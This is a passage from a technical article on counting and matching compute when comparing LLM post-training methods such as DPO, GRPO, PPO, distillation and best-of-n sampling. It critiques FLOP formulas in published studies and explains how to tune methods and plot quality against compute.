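| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 48 | 112NT | 5.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |

One H100 GPU can plausibly sustain 400 trillion FLOPs per second during training. At that rate, the GRPO pass would take 37 GPU-hours and the offline DPO pass about five. GRPO would take longer in practice because generation runs far below that rate.

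PPO uses less compute than GRPO here only because it draws one rollout per prompt. With eight, it would take 176NT. GRPO and best-of-8 supervised training each use 32NT to generate and score the same number of responses. That is 84% of the total for supervised training but only 29% for GRPO, which uses the rest to run the reference model, recompute probabilities and train on all eight rollouts.

The last column assumes that each pass repeats all the work, including the sampling. A method that reuses its samples can make more passes with the same compute. If supervised training samples only once, it uses 32NT per prompt at the start and 6NT for each pass over the stored winners, so GRPO's 112NT covers 13 passes instead of three. That version is offline, and passes over the same 60,000 responses may help little after the first few. A study that matches FLOPs should report which version it used.

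If a team using offline DPO had to generate and score the pairs itself with models of this size, it would use 8NT operations per prompt before training, and the compute budget would allow six and a half passes instead of seven. A team with a large public dataset could instead make a single pass over 420,000 different pairs.

Ignoring prompt tokens has little effect on the comparison in this example. If each prompt also has 1,000 tokens, offline DPO takes 32NT. GRPO takes 224NT if it processes the prompt separately for each rollout, or 210NT if it processes the prompt once for all eight rollouts during generation. The ratio stays at about seven.

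### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption of the example and leaves the others alone. All totals are in NT per prompt.

| Assumption | Offline DPO | Online DPO, 2 samples | Supervised, best of 8 | DPO, pair from 8 | GRPO, 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 16 | 24 | 38 | 48 | 112 |
| Reward model of 1 billion parameters | 16 | 20.5 | 24 | 34 | 98 |
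| Rule-based checker | 16 | 20 | 22 | 32 | 96 |
| Reward model of 70 billion parameters | 16 | 55 | 162 | 172 | 236 |
| Reference passes already stored | 12 | 24 | 38 | 48 | 112 |
| Low-rank adapters | 12 | 20 | 36 | 44 | 96 |
| Four updates per response | 52 | 60 | 56 | 84 | 256 |

The size of the reward model affects the compute of filtering more than that of the other methods, because filtering scores eight responses for each one it trains on. With a rule-based checker, which takes almost no FLOPs, GRPO's compute budget covers more than four passes of best-of-8 supervised training. With a 70-billion-parameter judge, it covers about one and a half, so filtered fine-tuning saves much less compute relative to GRPO.

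Storing the reference model's outputs saves compute only for methods that train on the same responses more than once. For offline DPO, the first pass still takes 16NT and each later pass takes 12NT, so seven passes take 88NT instead of 112NT. Online methods generate new responses each time, so they can't reuse stored outputs. They can drop the reference model by setting the KL penalty to zero, which reduces GRPO from 112NT to 96NT but also changes the objective.

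Repeated updates spread the compute used to generate a rollout over more training. Four updates per response raise GRPO's total to 256NT, but each update then takes 64NT per prompt instead of 112NT. A FLOP count doesn't measure whether the later updates teach the policy as much as the first. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026), which trains again on stored rollouts, compares methods at equal training FLOPs and leaves generation out. Its replay method also generated fewer tokens than the baseline, so including generation would only have widened the method's advantage. In a comparison of filtered fine-tuning with GRPO, leaving generation out would omit most of the filtering method's compute.

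The counts also assume that every rollout contributes to training. If the system drops half of the groups because all the rewards within each are equal, it uses another 32NT to generate and score a discarded group for every group it trains on, which raises GRPO's total to 144NT per useful prompt.

The effect can be much larger for agents, which read long inputs. In the baseline runs of *Divergent Paths*, generation took 89% of the FLOPs and training 11%. Since training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it, the policy must have processed about 24 times as many tokens during generation as during training. The generation count included every token the agent read or wrote in every rollout, while training used only groups with unequal rewards. The 8-billion-parameter example, where generation is a seventh of GRPO's total, would be a poor guide to how compute is divided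 in such a system.

### How published studies count

Published comparisons seldom use FLOPs. Liu and colleagues had a language model read 406 recent preprints on on-policy distillation. Among those with a teacher at least as large as the student, 70 included a GRPO baseline. Three of these reported that distillation needed less compute than GRPO, but none of the three measured compute in FLOPs.

Papers that do use FLOPs count them differently for GRPO, and two papers can reach the same total by counting different operations. Liu and colleagues count 10N per generated token: 2N for sampling, 2N for recomputing log-probabilities and 6N for the update. They train without a KL penalty, so they have no reference pass. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* also counts 10N, but it includes a reference pass instead of the recomputation and applies the figure to prompt tokens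 as well as response tokens.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counts the same items. It can omit recomputing the old probabilities because, if the policy makes only one update per batch, the forward pass inside that update already gives them exactly. A system that computes them separately would use 12N, which would raise the total for one of the paper's runs from about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ to 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

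*sGPO* (2026) also lists work totaling 10N but then uses 12N, to allow for overheads such as gradient accumulation and inefficient software. Inefficient software makes a run take longer without adding that much arithmetic, so the allowance belongs in a count of GPU-hours. The higher figure also makes the method look more efficient, because *sGPO* samples eight responses to each prompt before training to save on training later, and overestimating training compute overstates that saving.

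Other studies use 8N, with 2N for sampling and 6N for the update. *Reuse your FLOPs* counts prompt tokens in both terms, but *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) counts them only in the update. Neither includes a reference pass or a recomputation.

The 8N in *Neural Thickets* includes a reference pass but not sampling. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) use the same formula in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, although they turned the KL penalty off and so didn't need a reference pass. Their total happens to be correct because the sampling they left out takes 2N, the same as the reference pass they included, and the update takes the other 6N.

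| Source | Sampling | Reference | Recomputed log-probs | Update | Total per token | GRPO in the example, 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2N | none | 2N | 6N | 10N | 80NT |
| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | 2N | 2N | none | 6N | 10N | 80NT |
| *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* | 2N | 2N | none, or 2N | 6N | 10N or 12N | 80NT or 96NT |
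| *sGPO* | 2N | 2N | none | 6N | 10N, raised to 12N | 96NT |
| *Reuse your FLOPs* | 2N | none | none | 6N | 8N | 64NT |
| *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* | 2N | none | none | 6N | 8N | 64NT |
| *Neural Thickets* | none | 2N | none | 6N | 8N | 64NT |
| Hoy and colleagues | none | 2N | none | 6N | 8N | 64NT |

Offline DPO takes 16NT by the count above, so one GRPO pass equals four, five, six or seven offline DPO passes, depending on the formula. Some of this variation reflects real differences in whether the systems use a reference model or recompute probabilities. A copied formula is accurate only if it counts the forward and backward passes the system actually runs.

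None of the eight formulas includes a term for a learned reward model. This is correct when a program checks the answers, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues and *Reuse your FLOPs*. In preference optimization with a reward model as large as the policy, omitting the term would leave 16NT operations out of the totals for both GRPO and best-of-8 supervised training. That is 14% of GRPO's total but 42% of the supervised method's, so a formula borrowed from mathematics training understates the compute that filtering needs.

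The choice of formula also affects how long the baselines train. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the formula from *Neural Thickets* to match GRPO's compute with that of evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves toward those that score well. Evolution strategies need no backward pass, so the formula counts 2N for each altered model and 8N for each GRPO rollout, which makes 32 altered models equal to eight rollouts. But the formula leaves out the compute used to sample GRPO's rollouts. Including it would raise each rollout to 10N and allow 40 altered models, so the evolution strategies received a fifth less compute than GRPO. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) uses the same formulas and stopped its PPO baseline at 500 steps to keep the budgets comparable, but with sampling included, PPO would have had to stop sooner. The error favors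 GRPO and PPO, so correcting it would strengthen any result in favor of evolution strategies.

More detailed formulas can also be wrong. The one in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* has separate terms for attention, feed-forward layers, embeddings and sequence length. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the terms that don't depend on sequence length add up to about 45 billion FLOPs per token, close to the 6N of a full training pass. As printed, the formula then multiplies the sum by four for training tokens and by one for test tokens, giving roughly 24N and 6N where the standard rule gives 6N and 2N. The formula still works for comparing two training runs, because it overcounts both by the same factor. But it counts a forward pass as a quarter of a training pass instead of a third, so it understates the relative compute of methods that mostly generate.

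### The 688-fold overhead in a safety-alignment paper

The choice of formula mattered most in a comparison of offline and online DPO. In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) express each method's compute as a multiple of that used for supervised fine-tuning. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they report 2.0 for offline DPO, 2.1 for their own method and 688.3 for online DPO with eight samples per prompt. In the abstract, they say their method uses about 300 times less compute than online training.

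Sampling accounts for nearly all of the 688.3. The calculation assumes prompts of 128 tokens and a maximum length of 512, and counts one sampled response as 256 forward passes over a full sequence. However, the printed formula gives about 240. The formula adds up the lengths of the text before each new token, from 128 to 511, and divides by 512. This assumes that the model reprocesses the whole text for every token it generates, as it would without a key-value cache.

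Supervised training takes as much compute as three forward passes, since a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. The figure of 688.3 is a multiple of this, so it corresponds to about 2,065 forward passes per prompt. Generating eight samples at 256 passes each takes 2,048 of them, and training and scoring take the other 17.

With a cache, sampling one response takes as much arithmetic as one forward pass. The total falls from 2,065 forward passes to 25, or 8.3 times supervised training. This agrees with the 8-billion-parameter example, where DPO on a pair chosen from eight samples takes 48NT, eight times the 6NT for supervised training on one response. Online DPO would then need about four times the FLOPs of Deng and colleagues' method.

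Even that comparison may be too favorable to the new method, which also samples responses from the policy before training. Deng and colleagues count this step as one extra forward pass. If the new method drew eight responses per prompt, as their online method does, it would use 4.7 times as much compute as supervised training in a single epoch, and its advantage over online DPO would be less than twofold. The advantage would grow again over several epochs, because the online method draws new samples in each one.

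## Tuning each method for its budget and plotting quality against compute

Once researchers know the compute for one pass of each method, they can compare two methods at the same total compute, but the result holds only for that budget. A method that learns quickly may stop improving early, and a slower one may then overtake it, so the winner depends on when training stops. The learning rate (the size of each update) or group size that suits a short run is also often wrong for a long one. A fair comparison therefore needs several budgets, with each method tuned for each of them.

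### Why the winner can change with the budget

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems with known answers. They tested each model on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps and fitted the pass rate R, the share of correct answers, to the compute C spent so far:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

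R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Two of their fits show how much the budget matters. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 768 rollouts per update had a ceiling of 0.610 and made half its gain in 2,542 GPU-hours, with B = 1.92. With 2,048 rollouts per update, the ceiling was 0.645 and half the gain took 10,909 GPU-hours, with B = 1.70. The table gives pass rates calculated from these fits, assuming that both runs started at 30%.

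| GPU-hours | 768 rollouts per update | 2,048 rollouts per update |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 51.8% | 35.3% |
| 16,000 | 60.1% | 52.7% |
| 38,000 | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.7% |

Each row compares the two batch sizes at equal compute, with the same algorithm and data. The smaller batch leads by more than 16 points at 4,000 GPU-hours, but the larger batch leads by almost three at 100,000, so a study's conclusion about batch size would depend on where it stopped.

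The crossing point is much less certain than it looks in the table. When Khatri and colleagues ran the smaller-batch recipe three times, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, and they adopted 0.02 as their margin of error. The two ceilings differ by 0.035, so the difference is probably real. But raising the smaller batch's ceiling by 0.015 would move the crossing from 38,000 GPU-hours to about 55,000. The crossing also lies well beyond the three runs, which ended at 16,000 GPU-hours.

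These forecasts depend on the choice of curve. Studies of pre-training usually fit a power law, in which the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks by a constant factor each time compute doubles. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues leveled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to its data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the prediction to 0.74. The curve Khatri and colleagues used gave 0.645 with either starting point. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass over the training problems, because early progress follows a different pattern.

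These experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on the 8-billion-parameter model, and a curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the second half. Early tests of single design choices ran for only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, partly because some versions became unstable after that. A version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more responses hit the length limit, so a study that stopped at 4,000 would have missed the failure.

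### What changes the ceiling and what changes the speed

The fits for the larger experiments separate the two effects.

| Change to the standard recipe | Ceiling A | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (768 rollouts per update, 16 per prompt) | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 2,048 rollouts per update | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Responses of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
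| 8 rollouts per prompt, same batch | 0.585 | 2,542 |
| 32 rollouts per prompt, same batch | 0.595 | 2,936 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model (17 billion active parameters) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Larger batches and longer responses raise the ceiling but take more than four times as long to reach the halfway point. The larger model has a much higher ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Moving rollouts between prompts with the batch fixed left the curves essentially unchanged, according to Khatri and colleagues, although the fitted ceilings differ by slightly more than the paper's own margin.

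The effect of other choices depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues added 32-bit precision in the final layer to an early version of their recipe, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing it from the finished recipe hardly changed the ceiling. They also compared the loss from DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a looser upper limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability, with CISPO, which caps each token's weight but lets every token contribute to the update. CISPO had a much higher ceiling in the early version. In the finished recipe, both losses reached about the same ceiling, but CISPO got there faster, with B at 2.01 against 1.77 for DAPO.

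DAPO's ceiling also depended on its clipping threshold. Loosening the threshold raised the ceiling up to a point, then lowered it. One badly chosen setting can therefore cause a low ceiling, which longer training won't raise. If a study finds that GRPO levels off below a method that uses less compute, readers can't attribute the gap to the algorithm without knowing whether the researchers tuned GRPO's clipping, precision and batch size.

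The evidence is less consistent for asynchronous training, in which some GPUs generate while others train. The standard scheme generates several batches with one version of the policy before replacing it. A streaming scheme sends new weights to the generators after every update, even in the middle of a response. In the main experiments, the two schemes reach similar ceilings and streaming is clearly faster. The abstract also treats the choice between them as mostly a matter of efficiency, but an appendix describes it as one of the few choices that shift the ceiling. The plots measure compute in GPU-hours, so part of streaming's speed advantage comes from less idle time and would disappear if compute were measured in FLOPs.

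The shape of the curve can also depend on which problems are used for evaluation. In runs with smaller batches, the pass rate on problems held out from the training set was still rising after results on outside benchmarks had stopped improving. A plot should use the measure that the parity claim is about, and a second, independent one if the budget allows.

### How many rollouts per prompt each budget can use

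Group size has a large effect on GRPO's compute, and papers often set it once and leave it there. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, asked how it should change with the budget. They measured the sampling budget in rollouts:

$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M$$

B_p is the number of problems in a batch, n the number of rollouts per problem and M the number of updates. With a million rollouts and 32 problems per batch, using 8 rollouts per problem allows about 3,900 updates, while using 512 allows 61.

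The main experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems, one easy and one hard. The starting model solved the easy problems in 30% to 60% of attempts and the hard ones in at most about 6%. Cheng and colleagues tried group sizes from 8 to 2,048 and batches of 32 to 1,024 problems, within a limit on total rollouts per update. Including tests on other models and datasets, the study used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours.

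Small groups, with few rollouts per problem, improved faster at first than large groups but leveled off sooner, so the best group size rose with the budget. On the easy set, with 32 problems per batch, the best size stopped rising at 512 rollouts per problem, and even 2,048 gave no further improvement. On the hard set it stopped rising at a smaller size, and 512 gave a worse final result. The same pattern, with different stopping points, appeared for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In shorter tests of PPO and CISPO, larger groups also worked better at larger budgets.

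This result would be surprising for a single problem, where extra rollouts only reduce the noise in an update and theory favors making more updates instead. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to interference between problems, in which an update that helps with one makes the model worse at another. At equal compute, groups of 8 left some of the easy problems almost unsolved, while groups of 128 spread the improvement more evenly.

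They also tested whether large groups help only because they give a better estimate of the average reward. One run generated 256 rollouts per problem to estimate that average but trained on a random 64 of them. It did about as well as a run that generated only 64, and worse than one that trained on all 256. Most of the benefit came from training on more rollouts, so a GRPO variant that generates a large group and discards most of it at random would gain little from the extra sampling compute.

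The amount of data also limits the useful group size. With 6,000 training problems, performance kept rising up to groups of 512. With 500 problems, the best group size did not exceed 256, and larger groups led to overfitting. The best group size also depends on how success is measured. On the easy set, getting all four sampled answers right called for larger groups than getting at least one right, while on the hard set it called for smaller groups.

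On the easy set, changing the number of problems per batch moved the validation score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for the group size. On the hard set the two effects were closer, at 2.2% and 3.1%. Cheng and colleagues recommend setting the group size according to the compute budget, choosing the smallest batch of problems that trains stably, and using the remaining compute for more updates.

Khatri and colleagues' finding that group size hardly matters doesn't contradict this, because they tried only 8 to 32 rollouts per prompt and kept the batch at 768 rollouts, so a larger group always meant fewer prompts. They expected clearer differences at batches of 2,000 or more.

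Comparing GRPO with a method that uses less compute can be unfair if GRPO's group size is the same at every budget. With groups of 8, GRPO's curve will probably level off too early, making the other method look better at large budgets. GRPO will look wasteful at small budgets if the group size is 512. The best group size depends on the model and the data, so a study has to measure it for its own setup.

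### Giving both methods the same chance to be tuned

Changing one setting often requires changing another. Cheng and colleagues scaled the learning rate with the square root of the number of rollouts per update, starting from 10⁻⁶ at 1,024 rollouts, so an update with 16,384 rollouts uses 4 × 10⁻⁶. At 8,192 rollouts, keeping the rate constant slowed learning, and scaling it in proportion to the batch made training unstable. They also penalized movement away from the starting model on the easy problems but dropped the penalty on the hard ones, where it destabilized training.

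Liu and colleagues' comparison of GRPO with on-policy distillation shows how sharing a learning rate between methods can determine which one scores higher. They tried five rates for each method. GRPO's best score on competition mathematics ranged from 8.6% to 18.9% depending on the rate, while distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher ranged only from 14.1% to 18.4%. GRPO collapsed at the highest rate, so a study that used that rate for both methods would have found distillation far ahead. With each method at its own best rate, GRPO scored slightly higher and used 7.8 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOPs), against 14.3 for distillation. GRPO's best rate was the lowest one tested, so a lower rate might have done better.

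The number of tuning runs has to be equal too, since the best of many noisy runs looks better than the best of a few. If two methods are equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be 1.5 points above the mean, and the best of two will be 0.6 points above. The method with more runs therefore gains almost a point by luck. Rerunning the chosen settings with new random seeds, which change the order of the data and the sampled responses, removes most of this advantage.

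*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* describes two useful precautions. The supervised run that the researchers built on was in the top 10% of all their supervised runs, so they selected the reinforcement learning runs about as strictly, by averaging the best two of every ten. They also trained 1,370 configurations with randomly chosen settings, far too few to cover ten settings exhaustively, and used a bootstrap to estimate which values were reliably good. The bootstrap draws runs at random, with replacement, and records which value of a setting appears in the best run. After 1,000 repetitions, each value's share of wins indicates how much confidence to place in it. Values that were sampled more often get less weight per run, so they don't win just by appearing in more runs. The bootstrap can't reveal a good combination that was never trained.

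The best settings depended on how much supervised training came first. A curriculum that favored partly mastered tasks helped when reinforcement learning began from the untrained student, but hurt after supervised training. The best discount rate, which sets how much later rewards count, fell from above 0.9 to about 0.5 in heavily trained models. Tuning at a single budget and reusing those settings everywhere would have put some combinations at a disadvantage.

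### Drawing the curve and reading a crossing

To compare two methods, researchers can choose three or more compute budgets, each several times larger than the last. At every budget, they give each method the same number of tuning runs and use a validation set to select its settings. They then rerun those settings with at least three new seeds and measure quality on a separate test set. Finally, they plot the average and spread of quality at each budget, with compute on a logarithmic axis.

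Tuning each method at each budget takes a lot of compute. With two methods and budgets of 1, 4 and 16 units, five tuning runs and three final runs per method at each budget add up to 336 units, as much as 21 runs at the largest budget. Intermediate checkpoints reduce this total when the learning rate is constant, because one long run covers all the shorter ones. They are a poor substitute for separate runs when the learning rate falls to zero over the run, as it often does in supervised training and DPO. A checkpoint from halfway through such a run is saved while the learning rate is still high, and a run planned for half the budget would probably have produced a better model.

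Cheng and colleagues drew their curves from what they call record-breaking points. They divided the reward scale into narrow bins and kept only the first checkpoint to enter each higher bin, because any later checkpoint with the same score used more compute. They then fitted a smooth curve for each group size and took the highest curve at every budget to form the frontier, which shows the best quality available for each amount of compute. Comparing two methods requires a frontier for each.

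Selecting checkpoints that set record scores favors lucky measurements. With 300 validation problems and four answers to each, sampling noise alone can have a standard deviation of up to 1.4 points, and some of the bins were only half a point wide. Fitting a curve smooths out some of this luck, and measuring the selected checkpoints again with fresh samples would remove more of it.

A frontier can also hide a later collapse. In one of Liu and colleagues' distillation runs, the student reached 38.7% at step 80, nearly matching the best GRPO result, but fell to 26.0% by step 200. A team could get the higher score by testing often and stopping in time, but not by training for a planned 200 steps and keeping the final model. A study should therefore show the final checkpoints alongside the best ones.

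The vertical distance between two curves is the difference in quality at equal compute. The horizontal distance is the difference in compute at equal quality, which papers usually report as a saving. Estimates of this saving are unreliable near a ceiling, where the curve is almost flat. In the fit for the smaller batch above, going from 60.0% to 60.5% takes about 45% more compute, so a measurement error of half a point could look like a large saving. If one method's ceiling is below the target quality, that method can't reach the target with any amount of compute, and the ratio of the two methods' compute is meaningless.

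Researchers can report where two methods' curves cross by resampling the seeds, refitting both curves each time and giving the range of budgets in which they cross. One method is better below that range and the other is better above it, but the results are too uncertain to show which is better within it. Any crossing beyond the largest budget tested is a forecast from the fitted curves.

The choice of axis can also create or remove an advantage. At every point on an axis of training steps, a group of 512 has used 64 times as many rollouts as a group of 8, so the plot hides its early disadvantage in compute. Counting steps also leaves out the rollouts that DAPO's dynamic sampling discards and replaces. A method that matched DAPO step for step without generating replacements would tie with it on a plot against steps, but would need only a third of the rollouts at the threefold oversampling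 estimated for Olmo 3.

Measuring compute in rollouts or in tokens can lead to the same conclusions when responses have similar lengths. Cheng and colleagues repeated their analysis using generated tokens and found almost the same rise and leveling off in the best group size. The slope was gentler because models with higher scores also wrote longer responses. Rollouts are easier to plan with because nobody knows in advance how long the responses will become. Comparing methods that do different amounts of training on each rollout still requires measuring FLOPs.

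### Where the curve should start

A method that depends on earlier computation has used compute before its first update. If the comparison includes that compute, the method's curve should start to the right of zero on the compute axis.

*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* follows this rule. The 8-billion-parameter student first imitated the 70-billion-parameter model's successful demonstrations, and the researchers switched to GRPO at different points in this supervised training. The compute total includes failed demonstrations as well as successful ones, and the student's own rollouts.

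On new tasks from MiniWoB++, a set of simple web tasks, supervised training alone reached its best result at about 11 exaFLOPs. Supervised training followed by GRPO matched that result at about 6 exaFLOPs, 45% less. The final success rates were 63.3% for the combination, 56.7% for supervised training alone and 43.5% for reinforcement learning alone. Switching early, but not immediately, worked best. The offline data brought the policy to a level where it could earn rewards, and online training then improved it with less compute than further imitation would have needed. The curves average two seeds, and the compute axis excludes the 1,370 tuning runs.

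The size of the saving depends on how the larger model's generation compute is counted. The printed formula adds it to every pass over the data, and it makes up about 70% of each pass's compute. If later passes reused the same demonstrations, it should count only once. Both curves would then move to the left, and supervised training would gain more because it uses more passes.

*Reuse your FLOPs* raises a similar question about the model's own past work. In its method, the policy continues from prefixes, the opening parts of stored correct solutions, so that it can earn rewards on problems it would almost never solve from the beginning. The study counts the compute used to sample those solutions, so the prefix method's curve starts at that amount, while the curve for ordinary reinforcement learning starts at zero. Someone who already has the solutions from an earlier project can plot a second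 curve that leaves out the sampling compute.

Liu and colleagues give the clearest example of how much the starting point matters. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt. The model reached 33.9% on three sets of competition problems after 10.1 exaFLOPs of training. They then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the starting model.

| Way to reach 33.9% | This stage | With the teacher's training |
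|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 rollouts per prompt | 10.1 exaFLOPs | 10.1 exaFLOPs |
| Distillation, 8 rollouts per prompt | 1.62 exaFLOPs | 11.7 exaFLOPs |
| Distillation, 1 rollout per prompt | 0.2 exaFLOPs | 10.3 exaFLOPs |

GRPO used about six times as much compute as distillation with the same group size, and 50 times as much when distillation used one rollout per prompt. Most of the 50-fold reduction therefore depends on the smaller group. Distillation can learn from a single rollout because the teacher scores every token, but GRPO can't, because the average of a single reward is the reward itself and every advantage would be zero.

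The 50-fold reduction in compute covers only the distillation stage. The teacher already has the desired score, so a team that has the teacher could use it directly. Including the teacher's training, the lowest-compute distillation run takes about 2% more compute than GRPO alone.

Distillation can still use less total compute when it combines several skills. Liu and colleagues trained two specialist copies of the model, one on mathematics and one on code, using 10.7 exaFLOPs together. They then trained a single student on both subjects, with each specialist as the teacher for its own subject, which took another 0.55 exaFLOPs. Including the specialists' training, this pipeline matched the average score of one GRPO run on the mixed data with 42.0% less compute. With instruction following and general knowledge added, the reduction was 31.6%. The 42% figure is the relevant one for comparing complete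 recipes, and it is much smaller than the 98% implied by a 50-fold reduction.

Each specialist had its own settings, while the joint run used one batch size for both subjects. This difference may account for part of the 42% saving, although a second joint run with a separate batch size for each subject also did worse than the pipeline. Any extra compute spent finding the specialists' settings would reduce the saving.

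Group size also affected how GRPO compared with distillation from outside teachers, which were larger or more extensively trained models that the team hadn't made itself. With eight rollouts per prompt, GRPO generally beat distillation from these teachers at equal FLOPs. With one rollout per prompt, distillation made eight times as many updates from the same number of rollouts, and with an 8-billion-parameter teacher it reached 47.7% on mathematics, ahead of GRPO. GRPO still led on code and mixed subjects. A study that used only groups of eight would have missed the one setting in which the outside teacher won.

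### From verifiable rewards to learned preferences

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics, code and web tasks. Preference optimization usually relies on a learned reward model, and none of the experiments above compares GRPO with DPO on human preferences. So the specific ceilings, the group size of 512 and the percentage savings shouldn't be carried over to preference optimization.

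The shape of the curve may also differ. A correct answer remains correct however hard the policy optimizes for it, but with a learned reward model, real quality can peak and then fall while the score keeps rising, as Gao and colleagues found. The curve Khatri and colleagues fitted can only rise toward its ceiling, so it can't describe that decline. It would fit the reward model's score well, which would hide the overoptimization. A preference study should therefore plot quality as judged by people or a separate model. Plotting the training reward would also favor PPO and GRPO over DPO, since only the online methods maximize that score directly.

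Group size may also have a different effect with preference data. On hard mathematics problems, a larger group is more likely to include a rare correct answer. Reward models give graded scores that rarely tie, so even two responses usually provide something to learn from. Small groups might therefore be enough, but this would need to be tested on preference data.

The procedure carries over because it doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. DPO's learning rate and β need tuning at each budget, and its frontier also depends on how it uses additional compute. More passes over the same pairs may soon stop helping, while new pairs could continue to improve quality. A study that compares DPO on a fixed dataset with GRPO on unlimited fresh rollouts should also plot DPO with new pairs, and include the compute used to generate them in DPO's budget.

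## Best-of-n sampling as a substitute for training

The methods compared so far use most of their compute during training. Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights unchanged and instead uses compute on every prompt the system serves. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning as doing the work of inference during training rather than for every input. Which option takes less total compute depends on how many prompts the model will serve and how many samples from the starting model it takes to match one from the trained model.

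### What a larger n buys

Suppose the reward model ranks all possible responses to a prompt without ties. Let u be a response's quantile, the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher. A single sample is equally likely to land at any quantile. The best of n samples lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so best-of-n is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a single sample to produce a response at quantile u. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over best-of-n's own responses gives the KL divergence from the starting model:

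$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n for the best of n.

Researchers, including Gao and colleagues, long treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. The derivation above assumes that no response is sampled twice. If a question has only two equally likely answers, one better than the other, the true KL can't exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long free-form responses and moderate n, repeats are rare and the formula is nearly exact.

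Doubling n doubles the compute but raises the bound by only log 2 − 1/(2n), which is always less than 0.7 nats. The win rate shows the diminishing returns more directly. Beirami and colleagues also proved that best-of-n beats a single sample from the starting model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because that sample has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the highest-scoring of all n + 1 draws. Best-of-16 can therefore win at most 94% of the time, and best-of-64 raises that limit by less than five points for four times the compute.

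That limit applies to quality as scored by the reward model that selects the response. People may like the selected response much less than its score suggests, and Gao and colleagues found that real quality can start to fall when n is large enough.

### The break-even count

The break-even count is the number of served prompts after which training costs less than sampling. If C is the compute of the training run, and c₁ and cₙ are the compute needed to serve one prompt with one response and with best-of-n, it is

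$$M^{*}=\frac{C}{c_n-c_1}$$

In the example with 8 billion parameters, generating and scoring 16 candidates takes 64NT per served prompt, while a trained policy that answers once takes 2NT. The GRPO run used 112NT for each of its 60,000 prompts, or 6.72 million NT in total. The trained policy saves 62NT per served prompt, so the savings equal the training compute after about 108,000 served prompts. A service that receives 10,000 prompts a day would reach that number in 11 days.

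| n | Compute per served prompt | KL bound (nats) | Highest possible win rate | Prompts until the GRPO run pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8NT | 0.19 | 67% | 1,120,000 |
| 4 | 16NT | 0.64 | 80% | 480,000 |
| 8 | 32NT | 1.20 | 89% | 224,000 |
| 16 | 64NT | 1.84 | 94% | 108,000 |
| 32 | 128NT | 2.50 | 97% | 53,000 |
| 64 | 256NT | 3.17 | 98% | 26,000 |

Reducing n is the simplest way to make sampling competitive with training. With best-of-4, the service would have to handle almost half a million prompts before training used less total compute. A smaller reward model also helps, but it reduces the compute for GRPO too, since both methods use the reward model.

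| Change, with n = 16 | Best-of-16 per served prompt | GRPO per training prompt | Break-even count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64NT | 112NT | 108,000 |
| Reward model of 1 billion parameters | 36NT | 98NT | 173,000 |
| Rule-based checker | 32NT | 96NT | 192,000 |
| Reward model of 70 billion parameters | 312NT | 236NT | 46,000 |
| Weak candidates stopped early | 30NT | 112NT | 240,000 |

The last row assumes that the system generates a quarter of each of 16 candidates, scores these fragments, completes the best four and scores those in full. Beirami and colleagues cite speculative rejection, a method of this kind. They also describe choosing among continuations block by block, which generally reaches a similar balance of reward and KL with n one-tenth as large. Both approaches need a reward model that can evaluate unfinished text, but most reward models are trained on complete responses.

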